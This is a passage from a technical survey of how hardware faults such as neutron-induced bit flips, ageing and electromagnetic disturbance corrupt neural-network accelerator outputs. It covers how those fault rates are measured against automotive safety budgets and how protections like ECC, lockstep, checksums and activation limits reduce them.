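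The sceptics' strongest point is that a failure rate depends on a network's surroundings as well as the network. A detector that rarely fails in one city may do much worse in another where people dress differently or cross in other places. Kläs and colleagues try to account for this by assuming that the network fails every time it meets conditions it wasn't designed for. In the stop-sign example, they put the chance of meeting such conditions at 0.05%. The permitted failure rate is 0.2%, so the network has to achieve about 0.15% in testing. The assumption is suitably pessimistic, but the 0.05% usually depends partly on expert judgement. If the true figure were 0.3%, the car would miss the target even if the network made no mistakes in testing.

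## Finding how hardware faults corrupt outputs and how often

An accelerator in a car may have to stay below a few FIT, but that limit applies only to faults that violate a safety goal, and most hardware faults don't. To check a chip against its limit, engineers need to know how often faults occur and what share of them change the network's output enough to violate the goal. Both numbers depend on the kind of fault and where in the chip it occurs.

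### Physical causes

| Cause | Effect on the chip | Typical effect on the network |
|---|---|---|
| Neutrons and alpha particles | Flip stored bits or briefly disturb a computation | One wrong inference, or wrong ones until the device rewrites the bit |
| Low supply voltage | Bits flip more easily and signals arrive late | Scattered errors, often when the chip is busiest |
| Heat | Signals arrive late and parts wear faster | Errors that come and go with the temperature |
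| Ageing | Transistors slow down and finally fail | Occasional errors that become permanent |
| Manufacturing defects | A circuit is broken or weak from the start | The same error whenever certain inputs use the circuit |
| Electromagnetic disturbance | Stray currents in the wiring | A small error, lasting corruption or a hang |
| Drift in memories that compute in place | Stored weights slowly change | A gradual loss of accuracy |

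Most neutrons at ground level come from cosmic rays. A neutron has no electric charge, but when it hits an atom it can produce charged fragments that can flip a stored bit. *Soft Error Reliability Analysis of Vision Transformers* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that the chip's own packaging can also emit radiation, such as alpha particles. Engineers commonly assume about 13 fast neutrons per square centimetre per hour at sea level. The rate is nearly four times higher in Denver, so the same car would have more soft errors there.

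Slow neutrons can also flip bits if the chip contains boron-10, an isotope that splits when it absorbs a neutron. *High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units* (Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues, 2022) reports that Google's Coral Edge TPU, a small low-power accelerator, was on average 25 times less sensitive to slow neutrons than to fast ones in tests.

Omland, Peng and colleagues (2022) write in *API-Based Hardware Fault Simulation for DNN Accelerators* that smaller transistors run at lower voltages, which makes bit flips more likely. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace permanent faults to wear and to small variations in manufacturing. A worn circuit may at first fail only when the chip is hot or the voltage dips, so a workshop may not find the fault.

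Drift affects accelerators that store each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell and use the cells to compute. In phase-change memory, one candidate for such chips, the conductance falls with time roughly as $t^{-\nu}$. If $\nu$ is 0.05, a cell loses more than a third of its conductance between the first hour and the end of the first year, because $8{,}760^{-0.05} \approx 0.64$. Cells drift at different rates, which changes the weights relative to one another, so a single scale factor can't fully correct the drift.

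### One flipped bit in two number formats

In the earlier example, a neutron changed an 8-bit weight from 0.5 to −2.06. The change can be far larger if the chip stores the weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. This format has a sign bit $s$, eight exponent bits that form an integer $E$, and 23 bits that form a fraction $m$. The value is

$$(-1)^s \times 2^{E-127} \times (1+m).$$

For a weight of 0.5, $E$ is 126 and both $s$ and $m$ are zero. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to $E$, which turns the weight into $2^{127}$.

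| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| 32-bit format, top exponent bit | $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 32-bit format, second exponent bit | $2.7 \times 10^{-20}$ |
| 32-bit format, lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| 32-bit format, top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| 8-bit format, top bit | −2.06 |
| 8-bit format, second bit | 1.78 |
| 8-bit format, lowest bit | 0.48 |

Nearly all weights in a trained network lie between −2 and 2, so their top exponent bit is 0. Flipping that bit multiplies the weight by about $3 \times 10^{38}$ or turns it into infinity or "not a number". Flipping the second exponent bit of 0.5 shrinks the weight to almost zero, which is usually harmless because the network loses only one term of a long sum.

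A bit flip can change an 8-bit weight only by a limited amount. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Soft Error Influence on Neural Networks*, show that flipping the top bit changes an 8-bit value by the limit of the range the designer chose, and flipping the next bit changes it by half as much. If the range runs from about −2.56 to 2.56, flipping the top bit changes the weight by about 2.56. Choosing a narrower range reduces the largest change a flip can cause.

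In *Uncovering the Limits of ECCs in Vision Transformers*, Ahmadilivani, Roots and colleagues (2026) measured how much each bit matters in vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and relate every patch to every other. In one with 16-bit floating-point weights, only flips of the top exponent bit were critical. In 32-bit versions with about 182 million bits of weights, fewer than six random flips drastically lowered the average accuracy. Five random flips have about a 15% chance of hitting any weight's top exponent bit, so this average probably combines many runs with little damage and a few in which accuracy collapsed.

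*Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026) summarises a 2017 simulation study in which Li and colleagues had already identified the high exponent bits as the dangerous ones. Li's group also made an early comparison of an accelerator's error rates with the ISO 26262 budget. That comparison predates vision transformers, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

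### How an error fades or grows

Suppose the corrupted weight multiplies an activation of 0.8, and the other terms of the sum add up to 0.9. The correct result is $0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 1.3$. With the 8-bit error it is $0.9 - 2.06 \times 0.8 \approx -0.75$, so an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero outputs 0 instead of 1.3. If the other terms had added up to −1, the sum would have been negative with or without the fault, and the function would have output 0 either way, which engineers call masking.

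Many networks then apply max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small group of neighbours. If the neighbours of the wrong 0 include a 1.5, pooling gives 1.5 either way and the error disappears. But pooling masks only errors that make a value too small. If the fault had made the value too large, pooling would have kept the error and discarded the correct neighbours.

The 32-bit error is much harder to mask. The sum becomes about $1.4 \times 10^{38}$, which is positive and larger than any neighbour. Later layers can push it past the largest number the format can hold, which gives infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives "not a number". Any comparison with "not a number" is false, so software that keeps only boxes scoring above a threshold would discard all affected boxes, and the car would detect nothing on the road.

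Accelerators with 8-bit memories also mask errors when they rescale results. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip that adds up products in 32-bit registers and then rescales the total to eight bits. This drops the lowest bits, along with any small error in them, and clips totals that are too large. In vision transformers, the softmax function, which turns scores into proportions between 0 and 1, has a similar effect. Xue and colleagues found that the parts containing softmax were much less vulnerable than the plain layers that follow.

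### Faults that last beyond one frame

A wrong weight lasts longer than a wrong activation because the network computes new activations for each frame. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights across the whole image, so a wrong weight also affects every part of it.

How long an error lasts depends on how often the chip reloads its weights. In *EdgeCortix SAKURA-II Machine-Learning Accelerator SEE Heavy Ion Test Report*, Roffe, Stansberry and colleagues (2025) exposed an edge accelerator to heavy ions while it detected objects. Most data errors were small changes in confidence scores that disappeared at the next inference, probably because the chip reloaded the model from memory outside the beam. But sometimes the accelerator kept reporting wrong objects until the engineers restarted the system. Heavy ions are a hazard in space, so the test gives no error rate for cars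 or wearables, but both brief and persistent errors can also occur on the ground.

Kučerák and colleagues found that electromagnetic disturbance caused lasting errors in an Intel accelerator. At a particularly sensitive spot on the chip, the network's accuracy fell below 5% in 18% to 31% of trials and stayed there until they reloaded the model. Disturbing the chip while it was idle had the same effect, so checking the weights only when loading them would not be enough. In other trials the chip hung, which is easier to detect. Kučerák and colleagues warn that these percentages do not predict how often a device would fail in use.

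After 12 of the 22 lasting errors for which the full output was recorded, the network gave the same answer for every image. A heart monitor with such a fault might label every rhythm as normal, and the error could last for weeks if the wearer seldom restarts it.

Control circuits determine which computations run and where the results go, so a single fault in them can corrupt thousands of values. Tung and colleagues simulated permanent faults in a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), which divides its arithmetic among blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Control faults that led to silent data corruption often corrupted 20% to 75% of a block's output, whereas faults in the arithmetic circuits usually corrupted less. The control faults mostly left zeros where results should have been. For a pedestrian detector, zeros may be more dangerous than random numbers because they can look like an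 empty scene.

### Three ways to measure the effect of faults

For soft errors, the rate of wrong decisions is approximately

$$\lambda = \sum_i r_i \, n_i \, p_i,$$

where $r_i$ is the rate of flips per bit in part $i$ of the chip, $n_i$ is the number of bits in that part, and $p_i$ is the probability that a flip there changes the decision. A neutron beam can measure $\lambda$ for the exposed chip as a whole. Fault injection, in a circuit simulation or in the network's software, estimates $p_i$.

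| | Neutron beam | Circuit simulation | Injection in the model's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Run the real chip in an intense beam | Corrupt signals in a detailed model of the circuit | Change weights or activations as the network runs |
| Reveals | Error rate of the real chip | Where an error began and how it spread | How the network responds to wrong values |
| Misses | Where the error began, and ageing | How often faults occur | Control circuits, and how one fault spreads in the chip |
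| Cost | A finished chip and time at a rare facility | Up to days for one run of a large network | Ordinary computers, often thousands of runs a day |

ChipIR, a British facility for testing electronics, uses a neutron beam to speed up radiation testing. In one recent test, the beam produced about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second, so one minute of exposure equalled more than 1,800 years at sea level. NVIDIA measures FIT rates there to help decide how much error correction a chip needs, according to *Soft Error Rate Test Methodology for Advance Process Nodes* (Gupta, Lo and Callegari, 2024).

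Beam tests also reveal faults that engineers didn't think to simulate. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons* (2026), a network whose neurons communicate in pulses recognised handwritten digits in a neutron beam. Its accuracy was stable in runs of about 20 minutes but suddenly collapsed in two of six runs of about four hours. Simulated flips in the network's memory may not account for these collapses, and an engineer who relied on the simulations alone might have expected a slow decline.

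However, a beam test cannot show which circuit an error came from, because engineers can read few signals inside a finished chip. The test also comes late, when changing the design is expensive. Circuit simulation avoids both problems, but it is slow. In *Pre-Silicon Verification of Software Safety Mechanisms*, Nabil, Saied and colleagues cut simulation time a thousandfold by running the accelerator's design on special emulation hardware and simulating only the rest of the computer in software.

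Injecting faults into the network's weights or activations takes even less computation, but trying every combination is still impractical. Huang and colleagues consider searching for the five most fragile layers of a 153-layer network. At 20 seconds for each of the 654 million combinations, the search would take around 420 years.

The larger weakness of software injection is that it may model the wrong errors. Most tools flip one random bit at a time. In the GPU simulated by Tung and colleagues, single-bit flips made up less than 40% of the wrong but plausible values, and the upper bits flipped less often than the lower ones. When Rech Junior and colleagues aimed a neutron beam at a Coral chip performing convolutions, one neutron corrupted several results at once in roughly a quarter to a half of cases, and 91% of the errors were off by exactly one step on the 8-bit scale. Flipping a random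 bit in a single result would understate how many results such an error corrupts and overstate its size.

Many engineers therefore combine methods. Omland and colleagues modified a library of mathematical functions to corrupt results as a fault in a particular accelerator would. They ran hundreds of thousands of injections within hours on an ordinary processor, and they say a single run of a traditional simulation would have taken days. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) corrupts the inputs of individual instructions on a real GPU, because circuit simulation was too slow and faults injected in software did not spread realistically. *Cross-Layer Reliability Evaluation and Efficient Hardening of Large Vision Transformers Models* combines more than 70 hours of neutron-beam testing with more than 600 hours of software fault injection.

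These tests usually stop at the network's output. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that flips register bits in a driving system's processors as the system drives through simulated traffic. The errors can then spread through the rest of the driving software. This comes closer to testing the safety goal, but each fault needs a whole simulated drive, so engineers can test far fewer faults.

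### Measured error rates of the Coral Edge TPU

Google's Coral Edge TPU is a useful test case because it is cheap, consumes at most 2 watts and has input buffers without error protection. Rech Junior and colleagues exposed it to 3.41 trillion fast neutrons per square centimetre, equal to about 30 million years at sea level. They report each network's cross section $\sigma$, which is the number of errors divided by the number of neutrons per square centimetre. Multiplying it by the natural flux gives the failure rate:

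$$\text{FIT} = \sigma \times 13 \times 10^9.$$

An error counted as critical if it changed the class or number of objects, or moved an object so far that its box overlapped the correct one by less than half.

| Network | Task | Altered outputs | Critical share | Critical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | Classification | 235 FIT | 0.06% | 0.14 FIT |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 219 FIT | 0.11% | 0.24 FIT |
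| SSD MobileNet v2 | Detection | 716 FIT | 0.69% | 4.9 FIT |
| SSDLite MobileDet | Detection | 713 FIT | 4.73% | 34 FIT |

The FIT values in the table follow from the measured cross sections. The study's text gives about 270 FIT for ResNet-50, somewhat higher than the cross section measured for that network implies.

The two detectors have almost the same rate of altered outputs, but MobileDet has seven times as many critical errors. Rech Junior and colleagues suggest that this is because MobileDet produces half as many output values, so each one matters more. MobileDet's critical error rate of 34 FIT would exceed the 10 FIT budget of an ASIL D safety goal. However, the rate of dangerous failures could be much lower, because many critical errors may last only one frame, which the tracker can bridge, and some affect objects far from the car's path.

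The rates for the classifiers are less certain. If the beam time was divided evenly among the 16 programs tested, Inception v4 would have produced about 3,900 altered outputs, of which 0.06%, or only two or three, were critical. MobileDet would have had about 550 critical errors, enough for a fairly precise estimate.

At 219 FIT, a single device running ResNet-50 would give an altered output about once in 520 years. A million heart monitors with the same chip and error rate, worn day and night, would give about five altered outputs a day. If 0.11% of the altered outputs changed the label, there would be one wrong label about every six months across all the monitors. Soft errors would then add little to the mistakes the monitors make on working hardware.

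### Vision transformers in the beam

A group led from the University of Trento later tested vision transformers on the same chip (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025, *Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU*). The group exposed four chips at ChipIR to about 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre per second. Host computers outside the beam compared every output with the correct one. The group tested 18 configurations, from single building blocks to complete networks, for more than 266 hours.

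Coelho and colleagues equate this exposure to 258 billion years at the natural flux of New York City, but the unit should be hours:

$$\frac{266 \times 3{,}600 \times 3.5 \times 10^6}{13} \approx 2.58 \times 10^{11}\ \text{hours} \approx 29\ \text{million years}.$$

*Testing the robustness of new AI technology for image processing* (de Laune, 2025), the beam facility's account, repeats the figure of 258 billion years but elsewhere gives 250 million years. The mistake does not affect the comparisons between networks.

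A vision transformer's main component is the attention head, which calculates how strongly each patch of the image relates to the others. ViT-16, with 16 heads, had a FIT rate 5.31 times that of ViT-8, with eight, but it was also more accurate, at 97% against 93%. On a chip with a few hundred FIT, choosing the smaller network to reduce hardware errors is a bad trade, because it makes four more mistakes per hundred images, while hardware faults alter an output only once every few centuries.

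The number of heads explains at best part of the difference, though Coelho and colleagues consider it the main cause. Doubling the size of a single head barely changed the error rate, while a block with twice as many heads, each twice as large, had 2.51 times the error rate. That is only about half of the 5.31-fold difference, and three networks of another design, with eight heads each, had about the same error rate as ViT-16.

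The group gives these comparisons as numbers but shows the absolute FIT rates only in charts. The earlier test by Rech Junior and colleagues is a more convenient source for a budget, although it covers only convolutional networks.

The chip's intermediate results cannot be read out, so to find out which errors change the classification, the group ran parts of the network separately in the beam, recorded the corrupted outputs, and fed these into the complete network. Errors were most frequent in the transformer layers, which do most of the computing, but they rarely changed the classification. The network's first step, the patch embedding, converts patches of pixels into lists of numbers. Errors there changed the classification in about 15% of cases for ViT-8 and 20% for ViT-16.

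An error in the patch embedding, the first step, reaches every later layer. The patch embedding also has no bypass, whereas later layers add their results to a copy of their input, which dilutes errors. ViT-8 had 1.71 times as many altered outputs as a network that used overlapping convolutions for this step. A likely reason is that overlap lets neighbouring patches share information, so one corrupted patch matters less. Since the step takes little computing, it is also an obvious candidate for extra protection.

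### The most sensitive circuits in an accelerator

Jonckers and colleagues simulated a type of accelerator whose internal workings cannot be observed in a beam test. Like the Coral, it is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data move in step. They flipped random bits in its registers while it ran three small networks, and counted how often the classification changed.

Bit flips did the most damage in the 32-bit accumulators, which hold the running totals, and rarely mattered in the 8-bit registers. Accumulator flips changed the classification in up to 25% of cases for a simple digit reader, 2.5% for a convolutional digit reader and 30% for a similar network that classified colour photographs. A 32-bit register can hold a much larger error than an 8-bit one, and an accumulator keeps its value for longer, which gives a flip more time to affect the result.

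These percentages are the $p_i$ of the formula above, and a high $p_i$ does not necessarily mean a high failure rate. Arm's *When zero becomes one* gives a rate below 50 FIT per megabyte for modern flip-flops, the cells that make up registers. The accumulators in an array of 256 hold 1 kilobyte, so their flip rate would be at most about 0.05 FIT. Even if 30% of those flips changed the result, the accumulators would contribute at most about 0.015 FIT. An unprotected 8-megabyte memory with the same rate per bit could have a flip rate of up to 400 FIT, and if only 1% of those flips changed the result, it would still contribute up to 4 FIT. Engineers therefore have to consider the number of bits as well as the sensitivity of each one. This calculation does not cover permanent faults, which depend on the amount of circuitry and its wear.

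### GPUs and embedded driving chips

Cars often need more computing power than a Coral can provide. Of these studies, the one by Tung and colleagues, who worked mostly at NVIDIA, is the most detailed on permanent faults in large chips. It used 63 small test programs and more than three million hours of simulator time. About 25,000 combinations of fault and program led to silent data corruption, and about 28,000 led to a hang or an error that the chip detected. Silent data corruption therefore made up nearly half of the cases with any visible effect.

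Half of the corrupted values were zeros, and only 1% were infinite or "not a number". A program that checks only for these last two kinds of value would miss the other 99%. The simulated GPU is a data-centre product, so the percentages may not apply to a chip in a car, but driving computers also use GPUs with many parallel units and shared control circuits.

Nabil and colleagues studied NVDLA, an NVIDIA accelerator design that the company has used in chips for cars and robots. They kept faults active while the accelerator classified small images. One fault lowered accuracy by about 10%, and 32 simultaneous faults lowered it by 95%. An analysis tool had selected the faulty signals as critical, so a random fault would probably do less harm. Thirty-two independent faults are very unlikely to occur at once, but a single fault in a shared power supply could disturb many signals together.

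Programmable chips have an additional weakness because they store their circuit layout in memory, where a flipped bit can rewire the accelerator until the device rewrites that memory. *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal* (Brown, 2026) reports that up to 9% of random faults injected into this memory caused a hang or silent data corruption, depending on the network and the accelerator's settings. Brown tested an embedded AMD chip running a detector trained to find aircraft in satellite images, then checked the injection results with a proton beam.

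Faults can also come from the rest of the circuit board. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator* (Memon, Papadakis and Graczyk, 2026) reports both lost availability and silent output corruption in tests of another programmable AMD chip. All nine reported onsets occurred under a proton beam wide enough to hit the board's memory and other parts, and none under a narrower beam centred on the chip. Testing the accelerator alone can therefore miss faults that the finished product will have.

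### When neural networks tolerate faults

Engineers often say that neural networks are naturally fault-tolerant. Omland and colleagues explain that chip designers take advantage of this by giving the small caches and arithmetic units less protection, which leaves more room for computing.

There is good evidence that neural networks tolerate isolated soft errors. In every network that Rech Junior and colleagues tested on the Coral chip, more than 95% of the outputs altered by faults still led to the same decision. A network adds up many small contributions, so a soft error in one 8-bit activation rarely outweighs the rest. The error also disappears with the next frame. Networks probably tolerate such errors better than ordinary software, in which one wrong bit can send the program to the wrong instruction.

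But tolerance measured in one setting is a poor guide to tolerance in another. Huang and colleagues compared two studies of how flipped bits affect a network's accuracy. In one, accuracy dropped sharply at one wrong bit in ten million, while in the other it began to fall only above one in 100,000. Both results were correct, and they differed mainly because the networks stored their numbers differently. Xue and colleagues found that accuracy stayed nearly constant as the error rate rose and then fell steeply, so a network that is still accurate may be close to the error rate at which it fails.

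The claim is weakest for permanent faults and for faults in control circuits or in the exponents of floating-point weights, because none of these behaves like a small random disturbance that disappears with the next frame. Training a network to cope with noisy images will not help much if a control fault replaces half of a layer with zeros.

Tolerance also depends on the network's confidence without the fault. Jonckers and colleagues ran nearly the same network on digits, with 98.6% accuracy, and on colour photographs, with 70.8%. Bit flips in the accumulators changed the result more than ten times as often on the photographs, probably because the scores of the top two classes were closer together. The same should apply to a pedestrian detector. In the Trento tests, errors that left the classification of ViT-8 unchanged still shifted the probability of the correct class by about 4% on average.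 If a fault lowers a detector's score for a pedestrian by that much, a score of 0.91 falls to about 0.87, still far above a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.52 for a distant pedestrian at dusk falls just below it, and the detector misses the person.

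## Choosing hardware protections and calculating the remaining failure rate

Most hardware faults never change a network's decision, but the few that do can still occur more often than a safety goal allows. Engineers therefore add protections and calculate the failure rate that remains. They usually need several protections, because each covers only part of the chip or only some kinds of fault. Error-correcting memory, for example, does not protect against a fault in a multiplier.

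| Protection | Catches | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a stored word | Faults in arithmetic and control circuits | Extra memory |
| Lockstep | Any difference between two copies of a circuit | Errors common to both copies | Twice the circuits, or half the speed |
| Triple voting | A fault in one of three copies | Errors common to the copies, faults in the voter | Three times the circuits |
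| Checksums | Wrong results of matrix multiplication | Faults in other steps, often wrong weights | Slightly more computing |
| Activation limits | Values far outside the normal range | Wrong values within the range, including zeros | Almost none |
| Fault-aware training | Nothing, but the network tolerates more errors | Very large or widespread errors | Retraining and retesting |
| Periodic self-test | Permanent faults | Soft errors that disappear between tests | Computing time |

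### Error-correcting memory

An error-correcting code (ECC) adds check bits to each stored word. Each check bit records whether one group of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. When the chip reads the word, it recalculates the check bits and compares them with the stored values. Every bit belongs to a different combination of groups, so the pattern of mismatches shows which bit flipped, and the chip flips it back.

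The most common error-correcting code corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two, but can't locate them. Three flips can look like one, and then the circuit changes a correct bit and reports a successful correction. Designers reduce this risk by assigning neighbouring memory cells to different words, so a particle that flips several cells causes only one error per word. The chip also has to write corrected values back regularly, or single flips will accumulate into double ones.

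A typical error-correcting code adds seven check bits to every 32 bits of data, which takes 22% more memory. Shorter words need more check bits per bit of data. In *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs*, Raji, Zaree and Soroush (2025) report 47% extra chip area for a network that reads handwritten digits and has 16-bit weights. When they also had the circuit set a weight to zero if the code detected two flipped bits in it, the extra area rose only to 47.5%.

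| Share of bits flipped | No protection | ECC | ECC with zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 23.3% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.8% | 66.5% | 98.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.9% | 10.0% | 14.0% |

Zeroing works because a network usually stays accurate when a few weights are missing but loses accuracy when a few are very wrong. With one bit in 1,000 flipped at random, only about ten of the network's 80,680 weights would contain two or more flips. Those ten were apparently enough to lower the accuracy from 98.9% to 66.5%.

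Raji and colleagues report an improvement of more than 300% over plain ECC, but that figure comes from a test with one bit in ten flipped and at most two flips per weight. Accuracy rose from 10% to 31%, which is still too low to be useful. Radiation at ground level causes far fewer flips than even one per 1,000 bits. At 50 FIT per megabyte, the upper limit that Arm gives for flip-flops, that many flips would take about 19 million years to accumulate. The results are more relevant to worn memory, or to memory that runs at too low a voltage.

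### Duplicated and triplicated circuits

*Calibrating the Checksum* (2026) points out that ECC does not help with errors that arise during computation. The most direct way to catch these errors is lockstep, in which two copies of a circuit do the same work and a comparator checks that they agree. A mismatch reveals an error but not which copy is right, so the chip has to repeat the computation or stop. Paul Cunningham of the chip-design software company Cadence objects that duplicating an accelerator doubles its cost and drains the battery faster (Murphy, 2024, *Safety Grading in DNNs. Innovation in Verification*).

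*Safe-NEureka* (Tedeschi, Ghionda et al., 2026) avoids most of the extra chip area by using circuits the accelerator already has. The design is intended for satellites and has 16 processing elements. In its fast mode, all 16 share the work. In its redundant mode, two groups of eight compute the same piece of the output, and the chip compares the results before writing them to memory. One group runs a clock cycle behind the other, so a brief disturbance hits them at different steps. If the results differ, the chip recomputes only that piece, which takes as little as 90 clock cycles, or 0.18 microseconds.

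Three copies of the controller direct the processing elements by majority vote. This more than triples the controller's area, but the controller takes up only about a tenth of the accelerator. With ECC on the memory connection as well, the accelerator is 15% larger than the unprotected version.

Tedeschi and colleagues simulated 100,000 random soft errors for each of two types of layer. Without protection, 6.5% to 7.6% of the errors led to a wrong result. In redundant mode, only 0.20% to 0.25% did, and most of those were faults in a voter or the ECC circuits. The redundant mode cuts throughput by 48% and roughly doubles the energy per computation. A small network that detects whether a 96-by-96-pixel image contains a person took 5.2 milliseconds instead of 2.9. This would easily fit between two camera frames, but a detector for whole street scenes is much larger and might not finish in time.

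Both halves of the accelerator receive the same weights, so comparing their results cannot detect a weight that is already wrong in memory. Repeating the computation also does not help with a permanent fault, because the results would differ every time. The system around the accelerator therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and report the fault.

With three copies, a voter can pass on the majority result without any delay, but the copies add 200% more area. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) describes smaller versions that triplicate only the layers where faults most often change the decision. Engineers have to find these layers by injecting faults, then inject faults again to confirm that the protection works. They would probably have to repeat both steps whenever they retrain the network. Another option is to duplicate only part of the work. According to the comparison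 by Tedeschi and colleagues, the Aphelios processor duplicates its control logic and recomputes only the most significant outputs, which adds 31% more area, 33% more energy and 11% more delay.

### Checksums on matrix products

Most of a network's work is matrix multiplication, and a chip can check a matrix product with much less effort than it takes to compute it twice. Take the product

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

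Summing the columns of the first matrix gives (4, 6). Multiplying this row by the second matrix gives (62, 72), which must equal the column sums of the product. If a fault changes the 50 in the product to 58, the second column adds up to 80 instead of 72, so the chip detects an error of 8 in that column.

*V-ABFT* (2026) describes how to locate the error with a second checksum, which multiplies each entry by its position before adding. In the example, the second column should give $1 \times 22 + 2 \times 50 = 122$, a value the chip can also calculate from the two original matrices. The faulty column gives 138, which is 16 too high. Dividing 16 by 8, the error in the first checksum, gives 2, so the error is in the second row, and the chip can subtract 8 from that entry to correct it.

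This correction works only if the column has at most one error. When Rech Junior and colleagues put the Coral chip in a neutron beam, one neutron often corrupted several results at once. Several errors in a column still change its sum unless they cancel out, so detection is more reliable than correction.

For a first matrix with 256 rows, the basic check adds one row, or about 0.4% more multiplications, plus some additions. With fractional numbers, the check needs a tolerance because rounding makes the two sums differ slightly even on fault-free hardware. A tolerance that is too tight causes false alarms, and one that is too loose lets small errors through. Accelerators that multiply 8-bit integers can avoid this problem by running the check before the chip rescales the results, while the sums are still exact.

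Checksums often miss wrong weights. If the memory already contains a 9 instead of the 5 in the example, the chip uses the 9 to calculate both the product and the checksum, so the two match. A checksum of the correct weights, calculated in advance and stored separately, would reveal the error.

Transformers need more than the basic method because their attention layers use softmax, and the column sums of its output cannot be calculated from the column sums of its input. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos, 2025) covers a whole attention layer, including softmax, with a single check. The check adds 5.3% to hardware area and less than 1.9% to energy. *FT-Transformer* (2025) instead uses checksums for the multiplications and checks whether the softmax results lie within their theoretical range, recomputing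 them if they do not.

Two studies of language models reduce the work of protecting against faults by relying on the network's own tolerance of errors. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) applies checksums only to selected layers and recovers most of the accuracy lost to faults, at a fraction of the overhead of full protection. *Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) simulates a chip that detects arithmetic errors and drops the affected connections, since correcting the errors could take more work than the original computation. Engineers would have to test this method carefully on a pedestrian detector, because dropping a connection sets its contribution to zero, and too many zeros can make the detector miss pedestrians.

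### Limits on activation values

A limit on activations stops a very large faulty value from spreading through the network. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, ran each trained network on its training data and recorded the largest values in its layers. They added a step that reduces any larger value to the recorded maximum. If a layer normally produces values up to 20, a faulty value of $10^{38}$ becomes 20, and the network can often still reach the right decision.

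The limit reduced the share of injected faults that led to wrong output from 14.92% to 0.44% in image classifiers and from 23.76% to 2.49% in networks for driving. In one example, a fault changed a steering angle from 157° to −46°, and the limit brought it back to within half a degree of the original. The limit increased computation by an average of 0.53%. However, Chen and colleagues assumed that other protections covered the memory and that no faults occurred in control circuits.

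*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to faults in stored weights and used the limits as an alarm, triggered when a value left its normal range. The alarm detected over 99% of the harmful weight faults, and fewer than 1% of the alarms were false. The experiments used 32-bit floating-point numbers, in which almost all the harmful bit flips affected the top exponent bit and produced enormous values.

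These results are now mainly of historical interest for edge chips. A bit flip can't make an 8-bit weight enormous, and the flip from 0.5 to −2.06 in the earlier example may not push any activation past its limit. Limits also let zeros through, and half of the corrupted values in Tung and colleagues' simulated GPU were zeros. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, add that limits suit classifiers better than networks that output a quantity. A classifier's answer is correct as long as the right class has the highest score, whereas an error in a pedestrian's estimated distance matters in itself.

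Newer methods use the normal range of values to repair memory. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) protects GPU memory that has room for only 16 check bits per 256 bits of data, although a single fault can corrupt 32 bits. The memory controller gives each value a short label for the range it falls in and uses the check bits to protect the labels instead of the data. If a flip moves a value into another range, the controller recovers the original label from the check bits and replaces the value with a typical one from the correct range. It doesn't correct changes within a range because they rarely matter. The method can repair up to 64 wrong bits in a block if they lie in two values. With this protection, a small language model kept working with one bit in a million flipped, whereas a single badly placed flip could ruin the unprotected model.

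Ma and Bloom repair weights without storing check bits. During training, they push each row of weights towards a combination of 32 fixed waves. The chip can then estimate any weight from the others in its row and replace it if it deviates too far from the estimate. They tested this on six tasks where the network predicts a quantity. The networks could typically run 2.04 times as long without reloading their weights before prediction errors grew by 5%, compared with 1.62 times for ordinary ECC. The advantage over ECC probably depends on their fault model, in which a third of the particle strikes flip several adjacent bits.

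### Fault-aware training and a network that checks the output

In fault-aware training, engineers corrupt the network while it learns so that it doesn't depend on any single value. Ma and Bloom, for example, blank out a quarter of the inputs or weights in one block, or reverse the sign of 15% of the weights, and penalise changes in the network's prediction.

Fault-aware training adds no work when the network runs, but training takes longer, and the network may be less accurate when there are no faults. A manufacturer that has already tested and approved a network would have to retrain it and collect the evidence again. Fault-aware training also raises no alarm when a fault occurs. In a failure budget, it reduces the share of faults that are dangerous, but it does not count as diagnostic coverage, which is the share of dangerous faults that a protection detects or controls.

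Cano-Páez and colleagues leave the original network unchanged and add a small second network that examines its output scores. In one example, a flipped bit made a digit classifier read a 5 as a 7. For a real 7, the score for 6 is normally the lowest, but here it was among the highest. The second network learns such patterns from simulated faults and uses them to determine whether the classification is reliable.

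| Network checked | Extra parameters | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-S | 1.03% | 4.6% | 2.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.86% | 7.7% | 3.8% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.32% | 6.3% | 7.2% |
| MNASNet | 0.35% | 5.8% | 7.6% |
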